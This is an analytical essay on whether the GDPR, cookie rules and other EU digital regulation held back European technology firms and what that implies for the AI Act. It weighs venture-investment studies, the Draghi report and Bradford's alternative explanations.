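# The GDPR and EU technology regulation as a warning about the AI Act

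## What is the argument, and which laws is it about?

Critics of the European Union argue that EU law has held back European technology firms and that the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, will do the same to European AI. Their shorthand for this argument is the saying "America innovates, China replicates, Europe regulates." The precedent they usually cite is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, which has applied since 25 May 2018.

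Merli (2025), in *Europe's Innovators Are Waking Up*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*, presented the saying as the critics' summary of Europe. Their "Exhibit A" was the AI Act, which regulates an industry in which the region had yet to produce a major player. But the article also listed European successes such as Spotify, and blamed the gap with the United States partly on scarce venture capital (money invested in young companies in exchange for part ownership) and on national rules that still divide the European market.

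The phrase has circulated in American universities for years and its origin "remains unclear", according to Vision's *Beyond Overinvestment in Large Language Models*. The earliest use with a firm date appears to be a January 2024 column by Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. A blog post, *America innovates, China replicates* (2024), quoted the column on 2 February. Ip put the phrase in quotation marks and wrote that it had never been so apt, so it must be older than his column. By the summer it was common in Brussels. The New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof heard variants "again and again" at a meeting there of the Trilateral Commission, a forum for politicians and executives, according to a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Kristof* (2024).

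The variants of the saying differ mostly over China, while Europe's part stays the same. In some versions China copies. In the one that opens Ara's *Regulation, yes please* (2026), an opinion piece against the saying, it manufactures, and in Birchard's *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure* (2025) it innovates "some more". The part about China is probably the most outdated. The author Mehran Gul said in December 2026 that perceptions of China "often tend to lag reality by about five years", as quoted in Ganglani's *'U.S. invents, China scales' no longer explains the tech race* (2026).

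The complaint is older than any of these. In October 2018, five months after the GDPR began to apply, the American technology blog Techdirt published *Why Europe Will Never Build Its Own Digital Giants* (2018). It disputed an article in The Economist that blamed Europe's weakness on its many languages and patchwork of national laws. Techdirt called this an old excuse and pointed to "constant regulatory attacks by EU policymakers".

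### Three claims

Ip's column shows how quickly the argument usually moves. Ip cited a study by the economist Ginger Jin and two co-authors, who found that the GDPR depressed European venture investment relative to American, and then wrote: "History might be about to repeat with AI." Several steps lie between those two sentences. Written out, the argument makes three claims:

1. The GDPR and related rules reduced investment and innovation in European technology.
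2. This accounts for much of Europe's lag behind the United States and China.
3. The AI Act works through the same mechanisms and will have the same effect on European AI.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Even if the GDPR substantially reduced investment in European start-ups after 2018, most of the gap could have other causes, because Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giants by then. And if regulation does explain much of the gap, the AI Act might still affect fewer firms than the GDPR did, or burden them differently.

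The third claim also does not depend on the second. A new law could hurt young AI companies badly even if the old one explains little about why Europe has no Google. A good answer to the second claim therefore does not refute the other two.

US Vice President JD Vance made the argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, he warned the EU that it was "late to the race" in AI because its digital rules had stymied progress, and urged it to follow the American free-market approach. The European Conservative's *Transatlantic Tech Wars* also quotes him promising that American AI would never restrict citizens' free speech.

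*Europe's Innovation Lethargy Should Be a Lesson of What Not to Do* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, blames Europe's weak innovation on an attitude more than on any one law. It grants that the causes are "multifaceted" but gives "a key role" to the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act on a possible harm before they have proof of it. *Innovation Not Regulation* (2026), an op-ed from the FII Institute, a Saudi-based foundation, argues that Europe helped invent the technology behind the internet but the dominant platforms grew up elsewhere, and that Europe risks "a familiar mistake" with the AI Act.

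European executives have made the case too. More than 160 of them, from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter warning that the AI Act's compliance costs and liability risks could drive innovative firms and investors away. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes the letter and reports that Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, likened the Act to the GDPR, which he considers too complicated and burdensome. These forecasts come from people whom the law would regulate, most of them at very large companies, so they are decent evidence of managers' fears but only weak evidence of how the law affects start-ups.

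The argument gained official weight in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, counted regulation among Europe's handicaps in his competitiveness report to the European Commission. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, rejects the argument and attributes the technology gap to causes other than digital regulation. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, argues that the AI Act makes innovation easier because its duties vary with the risk.

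Many people take a position somewhere in between. Florent Ménégaux, the chief executive of the tyre maker Michelin, calls "America innovates, Europe regulates" an unfair simplification but takes it seriously as a warning (*In support of European regulation compatible with growth*, 2025). He adds that regulation alone cannot be responsible for the difference.

### The GDPR

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information about a living person who could be identified from it, either alone or combined with other information. This includes names, addresses, location records, customer numbers and, in most cases, the identifiers websites use to recognise a returning browser. The law therefore applies to almost every firm with customers or staff.

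A firm may collect, store or use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. The two that matter most here are consent and "legitimate interest". Consent must be a free, specific and informed choice, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. Legitimate interest lets a firm handle data without permission for a purpose of its own, such as preventing fraud, but the firm must need the data for that purpose and must weigh the purpose against the interests and rights of the people concerned. That weighing is a judgement call, and a regulator may later disagree with it.

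National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. When a firm operates in several member states, the authority in the country of its main EU base takes the lead, so the Irish authority handles many cases against American platforms. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

Cookie banners come mainly from the ePrivacy Directive, which is older than the GDPR. The directive requires consent before a website stores or reads non-essential data on a user's device, and the GDPR sets the standard that this consent has to meet.

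The GDPR also binds foreign firms that offer goods or services to people in the EU or track their behaviour there. These firms put up with it because the market is worth having. Dans (2024), in the Spanish column *Estados Unidos inventa China copia… y Europa regula*, counts more than 450 million fairly well-off customers and describes the occasional fine as the price of doing business in Europe. But an American firm and a European firm face the same rule when they serve the same customer in Munich, so critics need to explain why it would hold back Europe in particular. The most likely explanation is that a start-up in Berlin has to comply with the GDPR from its first customer, while one in Austin can grow large at home before it has to think about Europe.

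### The AI Act and the rules around it

The GDPR covers nearly everyone who handles personal data, while the AI Act sorts AI by what people use it for. It bans a short list of uses, including social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next tier, high-risk systems, includes those used in areas the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, credit scoring or education, and those that are safety components of products EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and complete a conformity assessment before selling it.

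Transparency duties are much lighter. For example, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The Act imposes almost no duties for most other AI software, such as spam filters.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own products. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes these rules as a governance track parallel to the risk classes, and notes that the Act exempts AI used solely for research. Providers of general-purpose models must document the model, inform the firms that build on it and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. Fines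 reach 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses and 3% for most other breaches.

Two other laws often come up in the same debate. The Digital Markets Act restrains a handful of very large platforms, for instance by forbidding them to rank their own services above rivals' services. The Digital Services Act sets procedures that online platforms must follow when moderating what users post.

The EU is already revising some of these laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, with one part on AI and another on data, privacy and cookies. The EU adopted the AI part in June 2026. It moved the duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Many articles and guides from before June 2026 still give the old dates. The bans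 have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the high-risk duties, the heaviest short of a ban, have not yet begun. As of December 2026, any figure for what those duties cost is therefore a forecast or an inference from another law.

The data part is still a proposal. The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament should follow with its own in early 2027. The two then have to agree on a common text. Until they do, the existing GDPR and cookie rules remain in force.

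### How a rule could hurt a young firm

The first and third claims require some mechanism by which a law weakens companies, and four are plausible.

The most familiar argument is about fixed compliance costs, which hardly grow with the size of the firm. If a legal review costs €100,000, it takes 10% of a start-up's €1 million budget but only 0.001% of a big company's €10 billion budget. In reality the big company pays more because it has more products to review, but its bill is unlikely to be 10,000 times as large, so the rule still favours incumbents.

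Legal uncertainty can deter even a firm that would gladly pay to comply if it knew how. Critics cite a dispute over the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission objected that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to obtain platform data, and TikTok answered that loosening its safeguards might breach the GDPR. *Europe's Tech Strategy*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, sides with TikTok and argues that even the most sophisticated firms "cannot be sure what compliance looks like". Meta and TikTok can afford to contest the issue, but a small company is more likely to drop the product, and an investor who cannot estimate the risk may not invest.

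Late changes to the rules add to the uncertainty, even when they ease the burden on companies. Michelin committed an extra €100 million to securing rubber that complied with the EU's deforestation law, and the EU then postponed the law twice. Ménégaux complains that the delay penalised companies that had prepared. The EU moved the start date for the AI Act's high-risk rules only weeks before they were due to apply, so firms that had prepared for the original date could make a similar complaint.

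A third route is through limits on the data firms may collect or share. These limits make some business models less valuable, especially those that rely on advertising or on training software with personal information. Ip reported that Jin and her co-authors suggested this as one reason investors might have pulled back. Large firms often suffer less because they gather data directly from their own users. After the GDPR, Apple let iPhone owners stop other companies' apps from tracking them but kept its own access to the data, which gave it an edge in personalised advertising. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, Bradford offers this as an example of regulation prompting innovation. It is one, but the same change would hurt a start-up that depended on that data.

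The last route is uneven enforcement. National authorities may interpret the same EU law differently, so a firm may face a new interpretation in each country it enters. Bradford accepts that this happens even where the EU has harmonised the law, and that it raises costs. The problem comes more from the differences between countries than from the strictness of the rule, so the remedy may be more European law rather than less. Ménégaux calls regulation "a double-edged sword, depending on whether it harmonises or makes things more difficult". A start-up can still be better off under one demanding law than under twenty-seven national ones, provided that the authorities apply it consistently.

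## What did the GDPR and the cookie rules cost European firms?

The best-known evidence that the GDPR reduced investment in European technology is the study Ip cited in his column, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*. In this 2021 paper in *Marketing Science*, Jian Jia, Ginger Jin and Liad Wagman found that European start-ups closed about a quarter fewer funding deals than they would have if they had kept pace with American ones.

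### Venture funding

Jia, Jin and Wagman used data on deals from January 2014 to April 2019 from two commercial databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert. The data covered more than two years before the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and almost a year after it began to apply in May 2018. The researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group the law affects with the change in a group it does not. Suppose German start-ups closed 100 deals a month before the law and 90 after it, while Californian start-ups went from 100 to 120. The method rests on the assumption that German deals would also have risen to 120 without the law, so the estimated effect is 30 lost deals a month, or 25%, although the German count fell by only ten.

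The estimate depends on the assumption that Europe and America would otherwise have moved in parallel. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), a short account of their research for an antitrust journal, reported no noticeable difference between the two trends before April 2016. That supports the assumption, but something other than the GDPR could still have caused the trends to diverge in 2018.

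The main result was a 26.1% fall in monthly deals relative to the United States, and a comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar figure. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, the fall was about 31% for ventures that depended heavily on data, 34% for early-stage deals and 30.3% for firms no more than three years old. Consumer-facing firms lost more than firms that sell to other businesses. Their losses began after the EU adopted the law in 2016, while business-facing firms did not lose deals until May 2018. There is no obvious reason why a general European slump would hit data-heavy firms hardest, so this pattern is decent evidence that the GDPR was at least partly responsible.

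The first draft of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), found that deals fell by 19% for firms up to three years old and by almost 30% for firms aged nine or more, with no significant change for firms in between. If compliance costs hurt young firms most, the oldest firms should have had the smallest fall.

Jia attributed the overall fall to personal data becoming more expensive to collect and riskier to hold, and to investors not knowing what each national authority would accept as compliance. The study cannot separate these causes. The difference matters for the remedy, because clearer guidance would reduce the uncertainty but do little for a firm whose business depended on data it may no longer use.

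### Why the figures differ

The same research circulates with three headline numbers: over 50%, 36% and 26%.

The largest estimate of the fall in venture investment comes from ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), which used the study's first draft. That draft covered July 2017 to September 2018, including only about four months under the GDPR. It estimated that the number of weekly deals fell by 17.6% and the money raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. ITIF combined the two figures to calculate that 82.4% as many deals, each worth 60.4% as much, would leave just under half the money.

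The 39.6% figure is too high because it is the raw coefficient, −0.396, from a regression on the logarithm of deal size. The correct conversion to a percentage is 1 − e^(−0.396), or about 33%, which makes the combined fall about 45%. Even that is hard to reconcile with the draft's direct estimate for total money raised, which was a fall of 26.5%, or 23% after the same correction. A fifth of the deals had no recorded amount, so any figure for money is less reliable than the figure for the number of deals.

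The 36% figure comes from *Academic study shows European startup investments diminished in the wake of GDPR*, an article in the advertising trade publication AdExchanger that did not explain how it was calculated. The International Association of Privacy Professionals repeated it in a news item, *Academic report*. The closest published number appears to be a 34.2% fall in deals relative to the rest of the world, which Luis Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament, cites on the blog Silicon Continent. But AdExchanger described its 36% as a drop in investment, and also reported that total EU investment stayed flat from 2017 to 2018 while totals elsewhere rose by 50%. By those totals, EU investment fell by a third relative to investment elsewhere but did not fall in absolute terms.

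The published estimate is that Europe had 26% fewer venture capital deals a month during roughly the first year of the GDPR than if it had kept pace with the United States. ITIF later called this a fall in venture capital investment, which most readers would take to mean the amount of money invested.

Relative figures can also count the same loss twice. If an investor backs a start-up in Austin instead of one in Berlin, Europe loses a deal and the American benchmark gains one, so the gap grows by two. Jia and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their estimates would be too high if money had moved this way.

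### American investors

In a follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 to see which investors had pulled back. EU deals with an American lead investor (the one who usually puts in the most money and does most of the checking) fell by 20.6% relative to the American benchmark. The decline reached 26% during the first ten months and had eased to about 15% by the end of 2019, so investors seem to have partly adapted.

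The draft's estimate of the lost American investment was about $1.6 billion a year. Deals with American participation brought an average member state roughly $55 million a month, and the estimated loss was a tenth of that, or $5.5 million a month in each of 24 countries. By the draft's averages, this is about 5% of everything that European ventures in the sample raised, which is a real cost but much smaller than the percentages above might suggest.

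*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reported no statistically significant decline among European investors. The draft's introduction makes the same claim, but its results table shows that deals with only European investors fell by 8.8%, a result marked as significant at the 5% level. European investors seem to have pulled back too, but by less. They also made fewer deals in the United States over the period, so something besides the GDPR was probably holding them back.

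Many American investors stayed in Europe but let a European investor lead. Such rounds rose by about 10%. Jia and colleagues interpreted this as American investors relying on partners who knew the local rules. A start-up in such a round still gets American money, but perhaps less advice and fewer contacts from its American investors.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a revised version by a slightly different team, uses a stricter design called triple difference, which adds a comparison between industries more and less exposed to data rules. A boom that lifted all American start-ups equally would not affect the estimate, because it would raise both groups. With this design, rounds that involved American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% in Europe's more exposed industries. This addresses much of the concern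 about an American boom, though one confined to data-heavy American firms would still inflate the result. The figure also covers only one type of round, so it does not measure the overall fall in European venture capital.

All of these estimates stop in 2019, and the pandemic makes the following years hard to interpret. Wagman told AdExchanger that the pace of EU investment had halved in late 2019 and 2020 and, unlike American investment, had not recovered, but Covid could explain that as easily as the GDPR. Wagman and Jia also acknowledge support from an outside institute, Data Catalyst. Much of the debate rests on this one group of researchers, so an independent replication would be valuable, though the outside support is no reason to dismiss their results.

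### Apps, data and web technology

According to Garicano's review on Silicon Continent, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps available in the Google Play store and that the entry of new ones halved in the following quarters. The new apps had about a quarter more users each, which suggests that developers dropped their less promising ideas first. But with half as many apps, each new generation still had almost 40% fewer users in total.

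The apps also became somewhat less intrusive, as the law intended. Because the store is global, a developer in Texas with European users had to comply as well. The study is therefore better evidence that the GDPR shrank the app market than that it disadvantaged European firms.

Demirer and three co-authors compared European firms with similar American firms that used the same large cloud-computing provider. Two years after the GDPR began to apply, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing, relative to the American firms. From this the researchers inferred that the law had made data about 20% more expensive, a figure that the Draghi report also uses. The 20% is the price rise that would explain the cutback in a model of how firms combine data and computing, rather than a charge that firms actually paid. Part of the cutback was intended, since the GDPR bars firms from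 keeping personal data they do not need.

Direct estimates of compliance costs are harder to trust. Garicano cites survey evidence of costs from $1.3 million for small companies to $70 million for larger ones. The small companies can hardly be start-ups, because the median angel or seed-stage round in Europe was only $0.51 million, according to the first draft of Jia and colleagues' paper. Garicano also describes a small Spanish company whose database of business contacts shrank from 300,000 firms to 15,000 on the day the GDPR took effect, because the company needed explicit consent to keep them. For such a company, the lost data probably mattered far more than the legal fees.

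The evidence on web technology fits the argument that the rules favour large firms. Websites rely on outside vendors for services such as advertising and audience measurement, and every vendor that handles visitors' data is a legal risk. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites cut their use of vendors by 15% after the GDPR began to apply and were more likely to keep the biggest ones. Concentration among vendors rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained the most. The change faded over time but persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

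A 2018 Bloomberg Opinion column argued that the early venture figures did not support the claim that the GDPR favoured Google and Facebook. The vendor study is better evidence on that question because it measures market shares directly. However, a company can gain market share while losing business. Peukert and colleagues, whom Garicano also cites, found that the whole market shrank and that Google lost less than its rivals.

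Website traffic is harder to measure, because a visitor who refuses tracking may disappear from a site's statistics while still buying something. In early results that Jia and colleagues cite, Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver found that recorded page views fell by 7.5% for EU firms and recorded conversions, such as purchases, fell by 12.5%.

Blind, Niebel and Rammer studied innovation more broadly and found that German firms shifted from radical innovations towards incremental ones. A count of new products could miss this shift, but it might matter a great deal, because critics complain about Europe's lack of giant companies rather than a shortage of minor improvements.

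### Where cookie banners came from

A cookie is a small text file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, for instance to remember what is in a shopping basket. Advertising networks also use cookies to follow people from site to site. *Ban Cookie Banners* (Klonick, 2025) recounts that a Dutch member of the European Parliament proposed in 2000 to forbid cookies without prior consent. Advertisers lobbied to "save the cookies", and the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 adopted a weaker rule that allowed sites to set cookies if they informed visitors and let them refuse.

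Then online tracking became a much bigger business. Google bought the advertising network DoubleClick for $3.1 billion in 2007, and its competitors made similar purchases. In 2009 the EU added today's consent requirement to the directive. The main exception, according to Legiscope's *Cookie Banner Fatigue*, covers whatever is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested, so the shopping basket needs no consent but an advertising tracker does.

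For years many sites met this rule with a notice telling visitors that they agreed to cookies by continuing to browse. Under the GDPR's stricter standard, that notice is no longer enough, because consent requires a clear action, and silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. Nor can a site rely on legitimate interest instead, because the directive requires consent for storing or reading information on a visitor's device, whatever the GDPR would allow a firm to do with the data afterwards. A site that wants to track visitors must therefore explain what its trackers are for and wait for a click before running them.

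The industry responded with the cookie banner, which *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) describes as the main way people have expressed their tracking preferences since 2018. Neither the GDPR nor the cookie rules prescribe a banner, and a site that sets only strictly necessary cookies does not need one. The complaint that the GDPR created the banners is about half right, because the GDPR made it much harder for sites to avoid really asking for consent.

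### What the banners cost

By one estimate, Europeans spend 575 million hours a year on cookie banners. Brands (2024), in *Europeans spend 575 Million hours per year clicking cookie banners*, credits the figure to Legiscope, which sells compliance software. Brands writes for Simple Analytics, which sells a rival to Google's audience-measurement tool. The total follows if about 405 million internet users each see about 1,020 banners a year and spend five seconds on each. At two seconds a banner, it drops to 230 million hours. Legiscope now says nobody can reliably estimate an EU-wide total without measuring how often people see banners and how long they spend on them.

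*The EU's plan to tackle 'cookie fatigue'* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that the Commission expects its reform to save businesses €820 million, the public sector €320 million and users €4.98 billion a year in productivity. The last figure again multiplies website visits by seconds, and Markeviciute suspects that it is inflated. Losing five seconds to a banner while choosing a film in the evening is annoying, but it does not reduce anyone's output. Only the €820 million is a direct cost to firms, and it is less than €2 per EU resident. Foreign companies with European visitors need banners too, so cookie rules can explain very little of Europe's technology gap.

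The reform, part of the Digital Omnibus, would let people accept or refuse cookies with a single click and make sites wait six months before repeating the question. People could also set their choice once in the browser, which would pass it to each site in machine-readable form. IAPP's *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU* recommends building on Global Privacy Control, an existing browser setting that signals an objection to tracking. California will require browsers to offer such a setting from 2027. One difficulty is that the Commission's text also calls for an automatic way to give consent.

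According to *Europe's Cookie Rules Are Broken*, a lobbying paper against the plan, a draft from Cyprus's presidency of the Council in the first half of 2026 extended the browser duty to operating systems, and twelve member states called for an impact assessment. The paper puts the cost to European businesses at €40–50 billion a year, or 30–35% of revenue, roughly seven times the total savings the Commission expects. The paper's backers have an obvious interest in a high number. But if the number is roughly right, much of today's advertising revenue depends on people who click "accept" to get rid of a banner and would refuse if a browser asked them once.

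The European Tech Alliance, an industry group, has a better objection. It fears that a few intermediaries would gain control over consent, and Google and Apple own the most widely used browsers. A reform meant to help European users and firms could therefore strengthen two American firms. Klonick would rather abolish banners, arguing that people click without reading and that advertisers now track them in other ways. If she is right, the banners are not worth having even if they cost firms little.

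### Benefits

These studies mostly measure what the rules cost, without putting a value on privacy. Jia and colleagues noted in 2018 that lower investment could benefit society if the firms that missed out would have done harm. Some European firms gained from the law. According to AdExchanger, monthly investments in European start-ups working on privacy and data security rose by 50% after the EU announced the GDPR, though this niche was too small to offset the losses elsewhere.

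The French data protection authority, the CNIL, estimated in 2025 that the GDPR's duty to tell people about data breaches had prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses from identity theft across the EU. A regulator has reasons to find that its law works, just as a lobby group has reasons to find the opposite. The estimate also leaves out most of what the law is meant to protect, such as people's control over what others know about them. One can't simply subtract it from the $1.6 billion a year in missing American investment, because investors who stay out of Europe still have their money and can use it elsewhere.

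## Does regulation explain why Europe has so few large technology firms?

In 2024 only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European, according to Mario Draghi's report to the European Commission, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). Draghi attributes this partly to regulation, and critics of EU technology law often quote him. But he also lists many other causes, and much of his criticism of regulation concerns differences between national rules rather than the strictness of EU ones.

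### The Draghi report

Draghi counts about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. The second figure comes from the research firm Cullen International (2024), which counted agencies in all the member states, so the average is about ten per country. No firm deals with all 270, and a count of laws does not show how burdensome each one is. But a start-up that expands from one country to five must deal with new authorities in each country it enters.

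The Draghi report's main complaint is that many EU laws follow the precautionary principle and dictate in advance how companies must operate. Draghi argues that only larger companies, which are often not European, can afford to comply, and that young ones may decide not to operate in the EU. *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, repeats his estimates that the GDPR costs small and medium-sized firms up to €500,000 a year each and large organisations up to €10 million. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, says more than half of Europe's small and medium-sized firms name regulation and paperwork as their greatest challenge. That figure covers such firms in general, so it is weak evidence about digital law.

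A European company that develops a large AI model has to satisfy both the GDPR and the AI Act. Draghi argues that limits on storing and processing data make it expensive to assemble large training sets, while American firms build them privately and the Chinese state can pool data centrally. The AI Act adds duties for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which some leading models had already exceeded by 2024.

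Draghi lists five ways in which regulation stops technology firms from growing. Two concern EU rules: the precautionary laws and the limits on data. The other three are differences between countries in procedures for protecting inventions, in public procurement, and in the requirements for opening a subsidiary abroad. Those requirements differ partly because governments add their own rules to EU laws ("gold-plating").

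Between 2008 and 2021, Europeans founded 147 start-ups that later became worth more than $1 billion, and 40 of them moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi says they moved because a company can reach more customers and become profitable sooner there than in a divided European market. The GDPR has little to do with this difference between the markets, and it did not apply until 2018, ten years into the period.

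Draghi argues that the root of the problem is an industrial structure that has hardly changed. The American companies that spent most on research were car and drug makers in the 2000s, software and hardware companies in the 2010s and digital companies in the 2020s. In Europe, carmakers dominated the top three throughout. The EU also has only three of the world's top 50 research institutions, ranked by publications in leading journals, while the United States has 21. Only about a third of the inventions that European universities patent reach the market.

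The report also covers scarce risk capital, skills gaps and energy prices. European companies pay two to three times as much as American ones for electricity and four to five times as much for gas. This matters for new data centres, but Europe lost its cheap Russian gas only after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so energy prices cannot explain why Europe has no Google. Draghi treats regulation as a serious obstacle for firms that are already growing, but when he explains why so few get that far, he starts with research and industry.

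Draghi criticised regulation more strongly a year later, in a speech on 16 September 2025 (*Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He said that European companies were demanding "a radical simplification of GDPR", including the rules that national governments had added. He thought the parts of the AI Act that already applied had caused no major complications, but he wanted to pause the high-risk rules "until we better understand the drawbacks". Businesses had repeatedly asked for such a delay (Kroet and Genovese, 2025), and the EU has since granted one.

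Most of the speech covered other topics, such as energy, defence, joint borrowing and a "28th regime" of optional EU-wide rules under which a young company could operate in all 27 countries. Two months later, *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* (Marcelin, 2025), written for the European Parliament's research service, said that simpler digital laws may not be enough to boost innovation.

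### Bradford's explanation

Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that the technology gap between the United States and Europe should not be attributed to lax American and strict European digital law, because American firms owe their rise to deeper features of their country's legal and economic system. Europe's handicaps, in her view, are a fragmented single market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and less success in attracting foreign talent.

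There is plenty of evidence that the EU market is fragmented. *Stepping Up Venture Capital to Finance Innovation in Europe* (Arnold, Claveres and Frie, 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, describes a market of 27 states and 24 languages. It cites several studies that found much higher barriers to trade between EU countries than within them, and services are even less integrated than goods. This especially hurts software companies, which pay most of their costs before the first sale and then profit from every extra customer.

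Some of these barriers come from language and culture, but others are national laws. A French founder who decides against expanding into Germany because of its employment law is held back by regulation, but not by the GDPR. Bradford and the critics may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

American venture capital funds total about €930 billion, roughly six times the €150 billion in the EU, according to *Europe's venture capital gap and the financing of high-growth firms* (Baumann, Gati and colleagues, 2026). The analysis, written for the European Central Bank, also shows that the gap widens in later funding rounds, when a company needs the most money. One reason for the gap is that American pension funds invest more in venture capital. According to Arnold and colleagues, private pension funds and insurers hold some $11.9 trillion in the EU and $42.5 trillion in the United States, and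 European rules can limit how much of it they put into venture capital. Banks, which dominate European finance, are a poor substitute for venture capital because a young software company has little property to offer as collateral.

Draghi thinks European start-ups raise less money partly because a divided market gives them less room to grow, so they need less. But Baumann and colleagues found signs of a real shortage. Among firms that had failed to complete a venture capital deal, the median European firm had almost twice as many employees as the median American one and was growing about 15 percentage points faster. Many of these European firms would presumably have found an investor in California.

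Bankruptcy law matters because most start-ups fail. Arnold and colleagues cite estimates that only 10–15% of start-ups that raised seed money between 2010 and 2013 reached a successful exit, such as a sale or a stock market listing. Winding up the rest is slow and expensive in some EU countries, and rigid labour law can add to the cost. This makes investors more cautious about backing risky companies. It is harder to say how many large firms Europe has lost this way.

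The evidence on talent is more anecdotal. In his address presenting the report, Draghi mentioned the many young Europeans who go to the United States to study and then start companies there. Google's Sergey Brin and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who are often cited as immigrant founders, arrived as children, so they are poor examples of the United States recruiting trained engineers.

Bradford's four causes would probably have produced a large gap even without any digital regulation. Digital regulation could still have had an effect, and her argument is compatible with the finding that the GDPR reduced venture deals.

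### Timing

Europe's lag is much older than the GDPR. Labour productivity in the EU rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, and has since fallen below 80%. The Draghi report attributes the reversal mainly to Europe's failure to profit from the internet, either by founding technology companies or by using the technology in other industries. Between 2000 and 2019, productivity outside the main technology sectors grew by 0.8% a year in the United States and 0.6% in ten EU countries, and Draghi considers the true difference close to zero.

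By 2024, no EU company founded from scratch in the previous fifty years was worth more than €100 billion, while all six American companies worth more than €1 trillion were founded in that period. Amazon dates from 1994, Google from 1998 and Facebook from 2004. The GDPR only began to apply in 2018, so it did not cause this gap, though it may have widened it. The EU's share of global technology revenue fell from 22% in 2013 to 18% in 2023, while the American share rose from 30% to 38%, and the GDPR applied for about half of that decade.

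Critics can reply that European privacy law also predates 2018. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive, and the ePrivacy Directive dates from 2002. Bruegel cites Goldfarb and Tucker (2011) among the evidence that privacy rules can reduce profits. They found that after the 2002 directive, banner advertisements in Europe became much less effective, relative to those elsewhere, at changing what people said they intended to buy. Advertising paid for the growth of Google and Facebook, so a European rival would have had less valuable advertising to sell in its home market during the same years.

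This is a good reply, but it explains only part of the lag. Member states had until October 1998 to apply the 1995 directive, and by then productivity had already begun to diverge. Goldfarb and Tucker measured stated intentions rather than investment or the number of new firms. Privacy law also has little to do with some of the industries where Europe is weakest. The largest European cloud provider, for example, has only 2% of the EU market, and cloud companies earn money by renting out computers rather than tracking people.

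### How much of the venture capital gap could the GDPR explain?

Venture capital investment averaged 0.2% of GDP a year in the EU and 0.7% in the United States between 2013 and 2023, according to Arnold and colleagues. ITIF (2025) reports the same averages for 2013 to 2022. As an illustration, suppose the GDPR had cut all EU venture investment by 26%, the published estimate for the fall in the number of deals. Without the law, EU investment would then have averaged about 0.27% of GDP (0.2 ÷ 0.74), which would have narrowed the 0.5-point gap with the United States by about 14%. To account for the whole gap, the GDPR would have had to eliminate 71% of EU venture investment.

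The result is sensitive to rounding because 0.2% is so small. The summary of the IMF paper gives the EU average as 0.3%, which would raise the share from 14% to about 26%. But it also puts the EU average at less than a third of the American average, which fits 0.2% and 0.7% better.

Some of the assumptions favour the critics. The calculation treats a fall in the number of deals as an equal fall in the money raised, and about half of the years in the average came before the GDPR applied. If the true loss were 5% of the money raised, roughly what the estimates for missing American investors imply, undoing it would close only 2% of the gap.

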